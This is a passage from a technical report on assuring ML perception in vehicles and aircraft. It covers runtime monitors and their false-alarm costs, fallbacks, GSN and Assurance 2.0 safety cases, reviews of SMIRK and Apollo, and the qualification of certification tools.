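Each image passed through the monitors in sequence. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone, and the OOD monitor checked four image properties, including brightness. After the detector ran, the box monitor, an OMS monitor, examined the features on which the detector had based its detections. The first three columns of results are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

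| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
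| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

All three together achieved the largest safety gain and caught 48% of the errors, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The last column shows that the detector was still wrong in 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, only slightly better than the 20.2% without any monitor. Much of the safety gain came from rejecting many images. The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the images and caught 20% of the errors, about what random alarms at the same rate would achieve. The box monitor did better, catching the same share of errors while rejecting 10.6% of the images.

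The way the gains add up is weak evidence for Dario and colleagues' view that the monitors complement each other, because three independent random alarms with the same individual catch rates would together have caught about 51% of the errors. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within its approved conditions.

The OOD monitor can also reject more images than expected when its limits come from training images. With the 1% limits that Dario and colleagues give as an example, it should reject at most about 4% of images like those used in training. It rejected almost five times that share of the test images, most likely because new runways look different.

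In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged every test image with extra brightness, fog, noise or two kinds of blur, each at three levels. Mild noise made the OOD monitor reject 99.8% of the images, although the detector was still right in 68% of them. The researchers consider such rejection acceptable because these conditions are rare. Medium frosted blur was more dangerous, because the detector was wrong in 38.6% of the images and the OOD and box monitors together caught only 29% of the errors. Under the heaviest noise, the box monitor alone caught 6% of the errors.

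### Fewer errors, but not always fewer accidents

The runway results are for single images, but an accident develops over many frames. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to detect a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran 53 versions of this scenario with smoke, sun flare, rain and other disturbances. The monitor checked the image contrast and whether the detector's boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next, and any alarm stopped the car.

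| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured per frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little downside. But about 15% of the runs would have ended in a collision without it, and it prevented only half of those collisions. The car also lost 80% of its driving time because it stayed stopped after the first alarm, so one early false alarm ruined a whole run. Even these results are optimistic, because the simulated car could stop from one frame to the next.

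False alarms can also cause harm directly. Guerin and colleagues examined a drone that has lost its position and has to land in a city. A network proposes landing areas, and the monitor re-examines them at higher resolution. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when areas were assessed individually, but only about a third when the assessment was based on where the drone would actually land. If the monitor rejects every safe area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, possibly over a road. In some cases, adding the monitor reduced safety.

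The same can happen to the stop-sign car. Suppose that one missed sign in 100 leads to a collision and that the car stops abruptly at every alarm. In 100,000 encounters, the monitor catches 95 misses and so prevents about 0.95 collisions. If one abrupt stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, the 2,093 alarms cause about 2.1. The monitor meets its target of 95%, but the car has more collisions than it would without the monitor. The monitor would cause as many collisions as it prevents if about one stop in 2,200 led to a collision. This comparison counts all collisions equally, although a crash at a junction may be more severe than a rear-end collision.

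### How much time an alarm leaves

For an alarm to be useful, the car needs

time to raise the alarm + time to complete the fallback < time until harm.

In Salvi and colleagues' safety case for a stopped car ahead, the tracker loses the car after 9 consecutive missed frames, and 5 more lead to a crash. Their calculation uses 10 frames a second, so the whole sequence lasts 1.4 seconds. A monitor that starts only when the tracker has lost the car has half a second left before the crash.

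A stop sign allows more time. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 52 metres to stop comfortably, so if the sign should be detectable from 80 metres, the alarm has to come within two seconds of the car reaching that distance. If the alarm came 25 metres before the sign, almost four seconds after the sign should have been detected, the car would have to brake at 4.6 m/s².

Filtering the monitor's output over several frames reduces false alarms but uses some of the time available to respond. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 2% of frames, and these alarms are independent, 97% of encounters lasting 170 frames contain at least one. Requiring three alarms in a row lowers that share to about 0.13% and takes only a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second. In practice the gain is smaller, because false alarms tend to cluster in neighbouring frames.

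Filtering rarely hides the errors that matter, because an error that lasts for only two frames seldom affects the tracker's output. The developer can therefore match the filter to the tracker. A tracker that can tolerate 9 missed frames doesn't need an alarm after the first, but waiting for all 9 would use up most of the available time in the stopped-car example.

### Choosing a fallback

Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies of monitors don't investigate the response to an alarm. For complex systems that rely on cameras, the usual responses are to hand control to a human or brake hard. They warn that a handover can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

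Milder responses to an alarm may be enough. Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that remove haze from the image, switch to a backup sensor or examine part of the scene at higher resolution. The system can also give a less specific answer. If it can't distinguish a car from a truck, for example, it can report a vehicle, which is often all the planner needs.

If these measures don't resolve the doubt, the car can slow down. From 40 km/h, it needs about 34 metres to stop comfortably, a third less than from 50 km/h. Driving 100 metres at the lower speed adds less than two seconds, so even a false alarm every 25 miles would be tolerable. Slowing down is also useful when the monitor reports only that a sign may be missing, because the car has no stop line to brake for. The developer can reserve a full stop for alarms that persist at the lower speed.

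Stopping is not always the safest final step. A car that stops in a live motorway lane becomes an obstacle, and one that pulls over has to find the hard shoulder, perhaps with the same camera that caused the alarm. The fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis, including which sensors still work. For example, a car can use lidar to follow the barrier to the shoulder, provided the condition that triggered the alarm doesn't also affect the lidar.

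Handover to a human works only if the alarm comes early. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control, the car travels 69 metres at 50 km/h. That leaves 11 of the original 80 metres, too few to stop in even with the hardest possible braking. An alarm about one particular sign is therefore a poor reason for a handover. Thickening fog is a better reason, because the car can slow down while the driver prepares.

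For a landing aircraft, the natural fallback is a go-around, which means climbing away and trying again. At 140 knots, the aircraft covers the last 3 nautical miles in about 77 seconds, but at the near end of the landing cone it is only two seconds from the aiming point. It also loses some height before it starts to climb. The camera system therefore has to raise any alarm while a go-around is still safe. A later alarm needs another response, such as continuing with a different source of position.

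### Weighing uncertainty by situation

The same alarm score can justify different responses in different situations. For each one, the relevant quantity is

risk = P(error, given the score and situation) × P(harm, given the error and situation).

Suppose the detector misses 1 sign in 2,000 in clear weather and 1 in 20 in fog, and that a certain score is ten times as common when it misses a sign as when it detects one. The probability of a miss after this score is about 0.5% in clear weather and 34% in fog. Speed also affects how much harm a miss can cause. At 10 km/h in a car park, a car can stop comfortably within 3 metres, so a higher probability of a miss is acceptable than at 50 km/h.

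*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds such a calculation for automated valet parking, in which a car finds a space without its driver. The safety requirement is that a moving car must not hit a pedestrian. The analysis starts with this collision and uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause it. Each event is then linked to measurable conditions such as light in lux, visibility in fog and the car's speed.

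They then turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network that combines these conditions with how well the training data cover relevant scenes, how thorough the tests were, and how uncertain the detector is. To measure that uncertainty, they run the detector several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and compare the outputs. When the car detects rain, the program sets "rain" to true in the network and recalculates the confidence in the detector.

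Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulations can refine them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the calculation in a driving simulator, but did not measure whether low confidence predicts errors. Until someone does, the calculated confidence is a structured expert opinion and shouldn't be used to decide when the car brakes.

The operating limits learned from simulations also need checking. One printed rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h under certain light and visibility conditions. Another includes speeds above about 57 km/h under the same conditions if rain stays below 1.84 centimetres an hour. Under those conditions, a car driving at 60 km/h in light rain would be both inside and outside the ODD.

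### Does the monitor need a monitor?

Like the detector, a learned monitor depends on data and has functional insufficiencies of its own. Critics can therefore ask what monitors the monitor, and where the chain ends. Salvi and colleagues' comparison of simple learned monitors with random alarms makes this a practical worry. A decision tree caught a missed object in 19.3% of all images, and random alarms did so in 20.2%. The decision tree raised slightly fewer needless alarms, but the difference is too small to support a safety case.

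One reply is that the monitor has a lower target to meet than the complete system. In the stop-sign illustration, the complete system is allowed to fail in 5 of 100,000 encounters, while the monitor is allowed to overlook 1 in 20 of the detector's misses. But the monitor's target applies only to encounters that the detector has missed, and these may be hard for the monitor too if it was trained on the same pictures as the detector.

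Ferreira and colleagues call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors, because simple components can be very reliable. This reasoning works well for a rule that compares a measured position with a written limit, but only partly for a box monitor. Engineers can verify that a box monitor compares the numbers correctly, but only tests can show whether its boxes separate right answers from wrong ones.

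Developers can also reduce the weaknesses that the detector and monitor share by having a different team develop the monitor with different data, or by using a different kind of sensor. Ferreira and colleagues favour separate development partly because it lets safety specialists contribute. As with redundant sensors, the developer still has to measure how often the two fail together.

A developer can test the detector, monitor and fallback as one system. If that system gets through 60,000 representative encounters without a harmful miss, the developer has the required evidence and doesn't need another monitor to check the first. But the evidence covers only conditions like those in the test, and one purpose of a monitor is to catch problems in other conditions. There, a learned monitor is still open to the objection that it needs its own monitor. A fixed limit on visibility or speed is easier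 to defend because its justification doesn't depend on another network recognising unfamiliar conditions.

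## Writing the safety case and looking for its faults

By this stage the developer has a braking calculation, a large test of the detector, perhaps some proofs, and a monitor with a known rate of false alarms. None of these alone shows that the car stops at stop signs. The safety case sets out which claim each result supports and what else must be true to conclude that the car stops.

### Drawing the argument

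Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, summarise its elements:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the detector finds stop signs in time".
- A strategy explains how the author splits a goal into smaller ones, for example by type of weather.
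- A solution is a reference to evidence, such as a test report.
- A context note fixes what the words mean, for example by pointing to the document that defines the ODD.
- An assumption is something the author takes as true without support.
- A justification gives the reason for a step.

One kind of arrow leads from a goal to whatever supports it, and another connects the goal to its context and assumptions. A diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished, so a reader can see where support is missing. The notation doesn't show where support is weak, because a diagram can be formally correct even if the goal "the detector is safe" rests on a single test report.

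### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learning components, divides the work into six stages. Each stage has a GSN pattern, which is an argument with blanks for the developer to fill in, and a list of documents to produce.

| Stage | What the developer must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component, with descriptions of the vehicle and its surroundings |
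| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the network, validated by expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Justified data requirements, three separate datasets (development, internal test, verification), a log of how the data arose, and validation results |
| 4. Learning | The chosen network, a log of design decisions, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results of tests and, where possible, proofs, with a justification of the verification data |
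| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, a check of the car's hardware and software, and integration test results |

The stages form a loop, because a result at one stage can force changes at an earlier one.

The stop-sign example that Paterson and colleagues use to illustrate the method is also good practice for a reviewer. Their version of SR2 limits the probability of reporting a non-existent sign to less than 1% per frame, which removes the ambiguity in Hawkins's wording. DR3 concerns boxes around stop signs, but the evidence for it is that labelling staff received training on partly hidden vehicles. This is probably a slip, but someone who checked only that the diagram showed evidence beneath the claim would miss it. Paterson and colleagues label the curve behind the fog result as illustrative. It shows what the evidence should look like, but a real safety case would need a measured curve.

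The pattern's most important assumption, made in the first stage, is that the analysis of the whole vehicle has given the component the right requirements. If it hasn't, the developer can complete all six stages correctly and still have an unsafe car. SR1, for example, permits a detector to miss one sign in 20 altogether. *The missing link* (2021) offers a safety-case template for this step, linking the safety requirements on the vehicle to the performance of its perception component.

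Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS must be combined with standards for the wider system, such as ISO 21448. They also list open problems, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective.

### The stop-sign argument, premise by premise

The argument below counts encounters with stop signs, rather than the share of frames used in SR1. Its top claim is that, within the ODD, the car runs no more than 5 in 100,000 stop signs. It assumes that the car travels at 50 km/h and gets no help from a map while driving.

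| Premise | Support | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the planner knows about a sign 52 metres ahead, the car stops at the line | Braking calculation, tests of planner and brakes | Ice, on which even gentle braking may fail |
| 2. The tracker confirms the sign by then, in the right lane, in all but 5 of 100,000 encounters | 60,000 test encounters without a miss | Encounters that share a sign or a rainy afternoon are not independent |
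| 3. The testers know about every sign the car passed | Survey of the route, manual review of the video | A sign that both the surveyors and the detector overlooked leaves no trace |
| 4. The test encounters resemble those in service | Comparison of weather, light and types of sign | Differences in features that nobody recorded |
| 5. The network in the car behaves like the one tested | Repeated tests on the car's computer | Software that rounds the network's weights |
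| 6. The car slows down or stops when it leaves the ODD | Verified rules, tests of the monitor and fallback | Conditions that no sensor measures |

Writing out the argument exposes an error in the arithmetic. Premise 2 allocates the whole failure allowance to the detector and leaves none for the planner and brakes in premise 1. If the planner and brakes cause one failure in 100,000 encounters, the detector may miss only 4 in 100,000, and the test grows from 60,000 encounters to about 75,000.

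Confidence in the top claim is also lower than the 95% that the test provides for premise 2. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six premises, the doubts can add up to 30%, leaving as little as 70% confidence that all six hold. The figure may be higher, because some doubts overlap. One way to carry the doubt about premise 3 into the result is to discount the measured recall for label errors, as in the earlier example.

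Robustness proofs have only a small place in this argument. They can support premise 5 by showing that slight differences in pixel values don't change the network's output on the verification images. The argument omits a learned monitor because this detector meets the allowance without one. For a detector that misses 1 sign in 1,000, the developer would have to split premise 2 into separate claims about the detector's miss rate, the share of misses the monitor catches and the time the fallback needs.

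### Searching for defeaters

Defeaters can challenge an argument's claim, its evidence or the link between them. A video of the car driving through a junction challenges the claim, while a wrongly labelled test set undermines the evidence. If the test routes had no roadworks, the evidence may be accurate, but it does not support a claim about roads with roadworks. The 2021 version of the GSN standard lets authors draw such counter-claims in the diagram and mark the elements they defeat.

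Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for faults a central part of writing a safety case. For each step, the author has to state why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The author and reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case, until they can find no more that would change the decision. They answer each defeater with its own argument, which refutes it, leads to a change in the system or explains why the remaining doubt is acceptable. They keep refuted defeaters on record so that the next reviewer can see which doubts others have already considered.

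Waymo uses tables that list claims with their limits and counter-arguments. A table is easier to read than a large diagram, but it shows less clearly which higher-level claims fail when a counter-argument succeeds.

Premise 5 of the stop-sign argument is a good one to challenge first. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the developers train the network with one software library, but the car's computer needs a lighter one that stores the weights less precisely. The defeater is that this rounding pushes faint signs below the detection threshold. A spot check of 1,000 recorded encounters in which both versions find every sign would not be an adequate answer, because it shows only that the conversion spoils fewer than about 300 encounters in 100,000, which is 60 times the allowance. Replaying all 60,000 encounters on the car's computer without a miss would be adequate. Running the original test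 on that computer would be simpler still, because the argument would then no longer need premise 5.

One objection to premise 4 is that the test routes contained no temporary stop signs at roadworks. Suppose that such signs make up one encounter in 500 and that the detector misses one in 20 of them. They alone would cause 10 misses in 100,000 encounters, twice the allowance, and the 60,000 encounters without a miss would not reveal the problem. A table like Waymo's would list the missing roadworks as the limit and the 10 misses as the counter-argument.

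To answer, the developer first needs a count of temporary signs in the area where the car will drive. The developer can then reserve part of the allowance for these signs, as in the fog example. If that part is one miss in 100,000 encounters, about 600 encounters with temporary signs without a miss would be enough. The developer could also exclude roadworks from the ODD, but the car would then have to recognise roadworks reliably, which moves the problem to premise 6. Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes suggests that this is not easy.

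### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can check

Few safety cases for learned perception are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes one that researchers and engineers from the Swedish institute RISE and several companies published in 2022, along with the software and 185 gigabytes of data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its developers followed AMLAS and produced all 34 documents that AMLAS required at the time.

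They kept the ODD as small as possible: a rural road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds, a YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the object resembles the training images, and a set of rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

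An alarm from this monitor therefore *prevents* braking. In their hazard analysis, the developers rated braking for a non-existent pedestrian as very hard for the driver to control, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses. That reasoning would not apply to a car without a driver.

An independent team tested the detector on simulated figures that the developers had not used in training. These are the results for the 158,066 images within 80 metres, except where a shorter distance is given:

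| | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Images with a missed pedestrian | 210 | 2,972 |
| Miss rate within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses. The trade was worse than it looks, because about half of the original false detections were of real children whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the true boxes, so braking for them would have been right.

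The published numbers don't support the testers' conclusion that SMIRK met all its requirements. One requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame, so at most 1% of sequences can have two or more misses. The table of results uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences have two or more misses, which is within the table's limit but above the one in the requirement.

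A second problem is that 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses involved the same figure, a male construction worker. The training set contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because of his work clothes. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres. If he appears in a third of the pedestrian images at that range, as the test design implies, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit. The testers examined children separately because they were the hardest for the detector to recognise, but they did not separately examine the construction worker, whom the monitor rejected most often.

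These misses matter more in a moving car because SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object, so one false alarm can cancel braking for the rest of the encounter. The developers also ran 25 simulated approaches to pedestrians, and SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them. Only four involved the construction worker, too few to rule out a problem of this size. Two approaches ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. About a second of full braking should have slowed it much more, and the safety case doesn't explain why it didn't.

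The SMIRK system is now mainly of historical interest, because its detector is several generations old and ISO 21448 was still a draft when the project began. But Paterson and colleagues still cite it as an independent trial of their method. The project also showed why such trials are rare. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the team removed most records of who had contributed what.

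### An outside audit of Apollo

*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) is an outside assessment of the perception system of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. It describes the stretch in detail, analyses the hazards there and derives 58 safety requirements, then checks whether Apollo's design provides for each one.

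It did for 38 of them. Most of the requirements specific to machine learning were among the 20 that it did not meet.

A design-level audit can find a missing safeguard but cannot measure how well an existing one works, so Apollo could still fail to meet the 38 requirements in a road test. Conversely, Baidu may do some of the missing work, such as checking training data, without publishing it. The result also applies only to version 7.0 on one stretch of road. The audit is most useful as a list of what a safety case for Apollo would have to add. Odu and colleagues later used Apollo to test whether language models can generate safety cases. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites their study, which is subtitled *Are we there yet?*

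### Do safety cases mislead the people who write them?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could cause harm. Critics also complain that safety cases turn into paperwork. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

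Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to remind authors of their purpose. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply to Leveson that requiring engineers to search for defeaters makes them do what she asks. But this search can also become routine if authors choose only defeaters they already know how to answer. A reviewer who did not write the argument and gets credit for finding faults is a better safeguard.

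SMIRK provides some evidence for both sides. Reviewers formally inspected its requirements, and engineers from outside the development team ran the verification, but the limit of 1% still became 3%. However, anyone can find the error by comparing two pages, because the developers published the whole argument. Nobody outside the project could have found it if the developers had stated only that SMIRK had passed its tests.

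### When one network does all the driving

All the requirements so far assume that the car has a detector whose output engineers can examine. An end-to-end network instead turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands. AV2.0, built by the British company Wayve, uses a single network for all driving tasks. Such a network need not produce a list of signs that a tester could compare with the real ones, and without that list SR1 to SR3 cannot be applied.

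The top claim of the stop-sign argument still makes sense, because testers can count how often the car stops at the line. But they can no longer rely on replaying recorded images to retest the network after an update, because those images show what the camera saw on the path that the old network chose. If the new network brakes earlier or steers differently, the recording no longer matches, and the developer needs a simulator or new test drives. When the car runs a stop sign, it is also harder to tell whether the network failed to recognise the sign or recognised it and chose the wrong action.

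Engineers can add an output that reports the road signs represented in the network's internal layers. This helps with diagnosis, but the part of the network that chooses the path may not use that information. A correct report of a stop sign therefore doesn't show that the car will stop.

*UniSTPA* (2025), one of several proposals for rebuilding the safety argument, extends an established hazard analysis to the layers inside the network and to every phase of its life, from data collection to deployment. When applied to an automated highway driving system, it found hazards that conventional analysis had overlooked, including flaws in scene design and biases in combining sensor data. Engineers can use these findings to set requirements, such as for the choice of training scenes, but the analysis does not provide a miss rate.

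*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's system. It divides the argument by development phase and then by six factors borrowed from manufacturing quality control, including people, methods and materials. Requirements count as a material because they determine what the developers train the network to do. Such an argument can expose careless work, but a careful team can still produce a network that runs one stop sign in 200, so the claim about the car's behaviour needs separate evidence from driving.

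The most recent proposals add a separate check while the car is driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* develops reusable arguments for networks that combine images, language and driving actions, using the SimLingo system. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) surrounds an end-to-end network with rules that keep the car in a state from which it can still stop. The researchers compared the same network with and without these rules, on familiar routes and on versions of them with changed objects and layouts.

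The guard's guarantee holds only if perception reports the hazard correctly, and the researchers left perception unchanged in their experiments. The detection requirement therefore still applies, now to whatever source supplies the guard's hazard information. The developer has to show how often that source misses a stop sign and whether it does so in the same encounters as the main network.

This and a count of how often the complete car stops would be a sensible basis for a safety case, but published work has not got that far. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review from August, finds that the public evidence still consists mainly of benchmark results and that formal verification of such networks is much less developed. The review predicts that practical systems will need mechanisms that monitor or limit the learned planner while the car is driving.

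## Software tools for certification and how far to trust them

Software tools produce, check or organize the evidence used to certify a perception system, but people judge whether that evidence is sufficient. A developer therefore has to know what each tool can show and what would happen if the tool were wrong.

### The tools by job

| Job | Tools | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
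| Formalising requirements | FRET (NASA) | Requirements in restricted English | Logical formulas, and conflicts between requirements |
| Describing the ODD | ASAM OpenODD (a format) | Limits on roads, weather and speed | A description that other software can read |
| Generating and searching scenarios | Scenic, VerifAI | A scene with ranges or probabilities, a simulator and a rule | Simulated scenes, including some that break the rule |
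| Checking labels | Cleanlab | Labels and a network's predictions | A list of suspicious labels |
| Verifying networks | α,β-CROWN, Prophecy | A trained network and, for α,β-CROWN, a property to prove | A proof, a counterexample or no answer |
| Comparing OOD detectors | OpenOOD, pytorch-ood, OODEEL | A network, with familiar and unusual images | Scores for each detector |
| Generating monitors | Copilot, RTLola | Rules about measurements over time | A monitor that checks the rules |
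| Building safety cases | AdvoCATE (NASA), Clarissa (for Assurance 2.0) | Claims, arguments and evidence | A linked argument that software can search for gaps |

Research groups wrote many of these tools, and support can end when a grant ends. α,β-CROWN took part in this year's verification competition, so someone is still developing it. The perception system's developer should check when each tool was last released and whether anyone fixes reported faults, then keep a copy of the exact version used.

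A tool can also be well maintained but unsuitable for the task. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* names the three toolkits for OOD detectors, but most of the available methods are for image classifiers, so the developer of a stop-sign system would have to adapt them.

### Where a requirement gets lost

The safety case requires the tracker to confirm each stop sign before the car comes within 52 metres of it, in all but 5 of 100,000 encounters. An engineer would type this into FRET roughly as "when distance_to_sign <= 52 tracker shall immediately satisfy sign_confirmed". FRET colour-codes the parts of the sentence and translates it into temporal logic.

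It can also check realizability, meaning whether any component could meet all the requirements together, whatever happens around it. Suppose the tracker must also report no signs while the image is too dark. If the image is dark when the car reaches 52 metres, no tracker can meet both requirements, and the check finds this conflict before anyone has trained a network. But the check treats the distance to the sign as a known input, while a real tracker has to estimate it from pixels, so a requirement can pass the check even if no detector can meet it.

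This step drops the permitted miss rate. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, NASA's Brat explains that FRET's logic could not express probabilities without an extension. The formula therefore forbids every miss, even one sign in a million. The developer has to record the limit of 5 in 100,000 somewhere else, where a program that reads only the formula won't find it. Brat described FRET as it was in 2021, so a developer should check whether the current version can express probabilities.

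Fog causes a different problem, because the tools and the image labels may describe it in different terms. An OpenODD file can state a minimum visibility of 200 metres, and a Scenic program can place a sign 80 metres ahead and pick a random visibility above that minimum. But if the labelling staff recorded only "low" or "medium" fog for the real test images, no program can select the images inside the ODD. Someone has to write and maintain a translation between the fog labels and visibility in metres.

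VerifAI can vary the visibility, the angle of the sun and the position of a sign to find scenes where the perception system misses the sign. Because the search favours difficult scenes, the proportion of misses it finds does not estimate the miss rate on the road.

The test images also have to be new to the network. Brat describes NASA software that cuts a video into blocks, assigns each block to training or testing, and discards the frames at the edges of the test blocks. Separation in time isn't enough for stop signs, because a car may pass the same sign again a week later. The software would also need each sign's location.

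Label checkers such as Cleanlab flag labels that differ from a network's predictions. They can't reveal a sign that the labellers missed and the network also failed to detect.

A network verifier can't accept the requirement, so the engineer has to substitute a narrower property, such as robustness to slight changes in a single image. Prophecy instead analyzes the network to infer conditions under which it appears to give a certain answer, then tries to prove that the network always gives that answer under those conditions. The engineer still has to explain what such a condition means on the road.

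Schubert and colleagues mention a toolchain that turns written requirements into monitors for ROS 2, a common software platform for robots. But a car in service can't count the signs it has missed, so a monitor generated from the requirement on missed signs would have to rely on an indirect measure. It would then check a different rule from the one in the safety case.

AdvoCATE can link a safety claim to its test report and show which parts of the argument a change affects. NASA demonstrated such links in 2021 with a system that uses neural networks to track a centre line. But a link doesn't reveal mismatched units, such as when the claim counts encounters and the report counts frames. One remedy is to store the requirement's limit, unit and test data version in a single record with its own identifier, and have every later program read them from there.

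### What tool qualification asks

Tool qualification is the evidence that a tool can be trusted for its role in a project. ISO 26262 starts with the tool's impact, which is whether a fault in it could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected. If so, engineers rate their confidence that they would prevent or detect the fault by other means. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1, which needs no qualification, medium confidence gives level 2, and low confidence gives level 3.

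*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes several ways to qualify a tool, including experience from earlier use, an assessment of its development, and validation with tests. The project team chose validation and considered a subset of the possible test cases sufficient. That is reasonable only if the subset covers the kinds of fault that could hide a safety problem.

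Under ISO 26262, a tool's confidence level depends on how the project uses the tool, not on the tool's quality. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) describes a framework whose unit tests, wide use and independent validation allow it to "achieve" level 2. Such evidence can justify using a tool at level 2, but it doesn't determine the tool's level.

According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), a tool's user is fully responsible for qualifying it for each specific use, even if the supplier provides a certificate. The supplier can help with a qualification kit that contains requirements, instructions, known error messages and test reports. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Kind 2, a verification program whose kit includes tests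 for the features of its modelling language.

In aviation, a tool must be qualified when it replaces or reduces work and nobody separately verifies its output. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, then assigns a tool qualification level (TQL), and DO-330 states what each level requires. TQL-1 is the strictest. The columns below run from software whose failure could be catastrophic (A) to software whose failure would have minor effects (D).

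| What a fault in the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where the result also justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

### A labelling tool, a training framework and a recall script

Here is one plausible way to classify three tools from the stop-sign project. Another project could reach different levels if it had other checks.

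| Tool | Possible fault | What else could catch it | ISO 26262 level | Aviation category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling tool, for training images | Boxes leave out the hidden part of a sign | A test with separately labelled images | 1 or 2 | Could introduce an error |
| Labelling tool, for test images | Some signs have no label | Manual review of the video | 2 or 3 | Could miss an error |
| Training framework | The network's weights are wrong | A test of the finished network | 1 or 2 | Could introduce an error |
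| Recall script | Some misses are not in the count | Little, unless someone checks the script | 3 | Could miss an error |

The same labelling program appears twice because a bad training label makes the detector worse, while a missing test label makes it seem better than it is. The aviation category for training labels is debatable because the aircraft carries the weights trained on the labels but not the labels themselves. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, recommends new standards specific to AI.

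Training frameworks seem to be the hardest case, because they are large and their output goes straight into the car. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that developers of automated vehicles often rely on open-source tools and libraries that were not developed to the standard. According to the 2019 paper on machine-learning products, such tools will probably be classed as level 2 or 3, because other means rarely reveal their errors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* leaves the claim about the machine-learning platform to a separate safety argument.

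The lower level in the table depends on an independent test of the finished network. A fault in the framework may be impossible to spot in the weights, but if it makes the detector miss signs during the test, the misses appear in the results. Faults that show up only in untested conditions remain a danger, as do errors from any other cause that show up only in those conditions.

All of this relies on the counting script, which may be only 50 lines long. Suppose it matches a list of detections with a list of labelled signs and keeps only the encounters that appear in both. If the detector completely misses 300 of 60,000 signs, the script drops those 300 encounters and reports that the detector found all of the remaining 59,700. The safety case then cites a test with no misses, although the true miss rate is 500 in 100,000, a hundred times the allowance.

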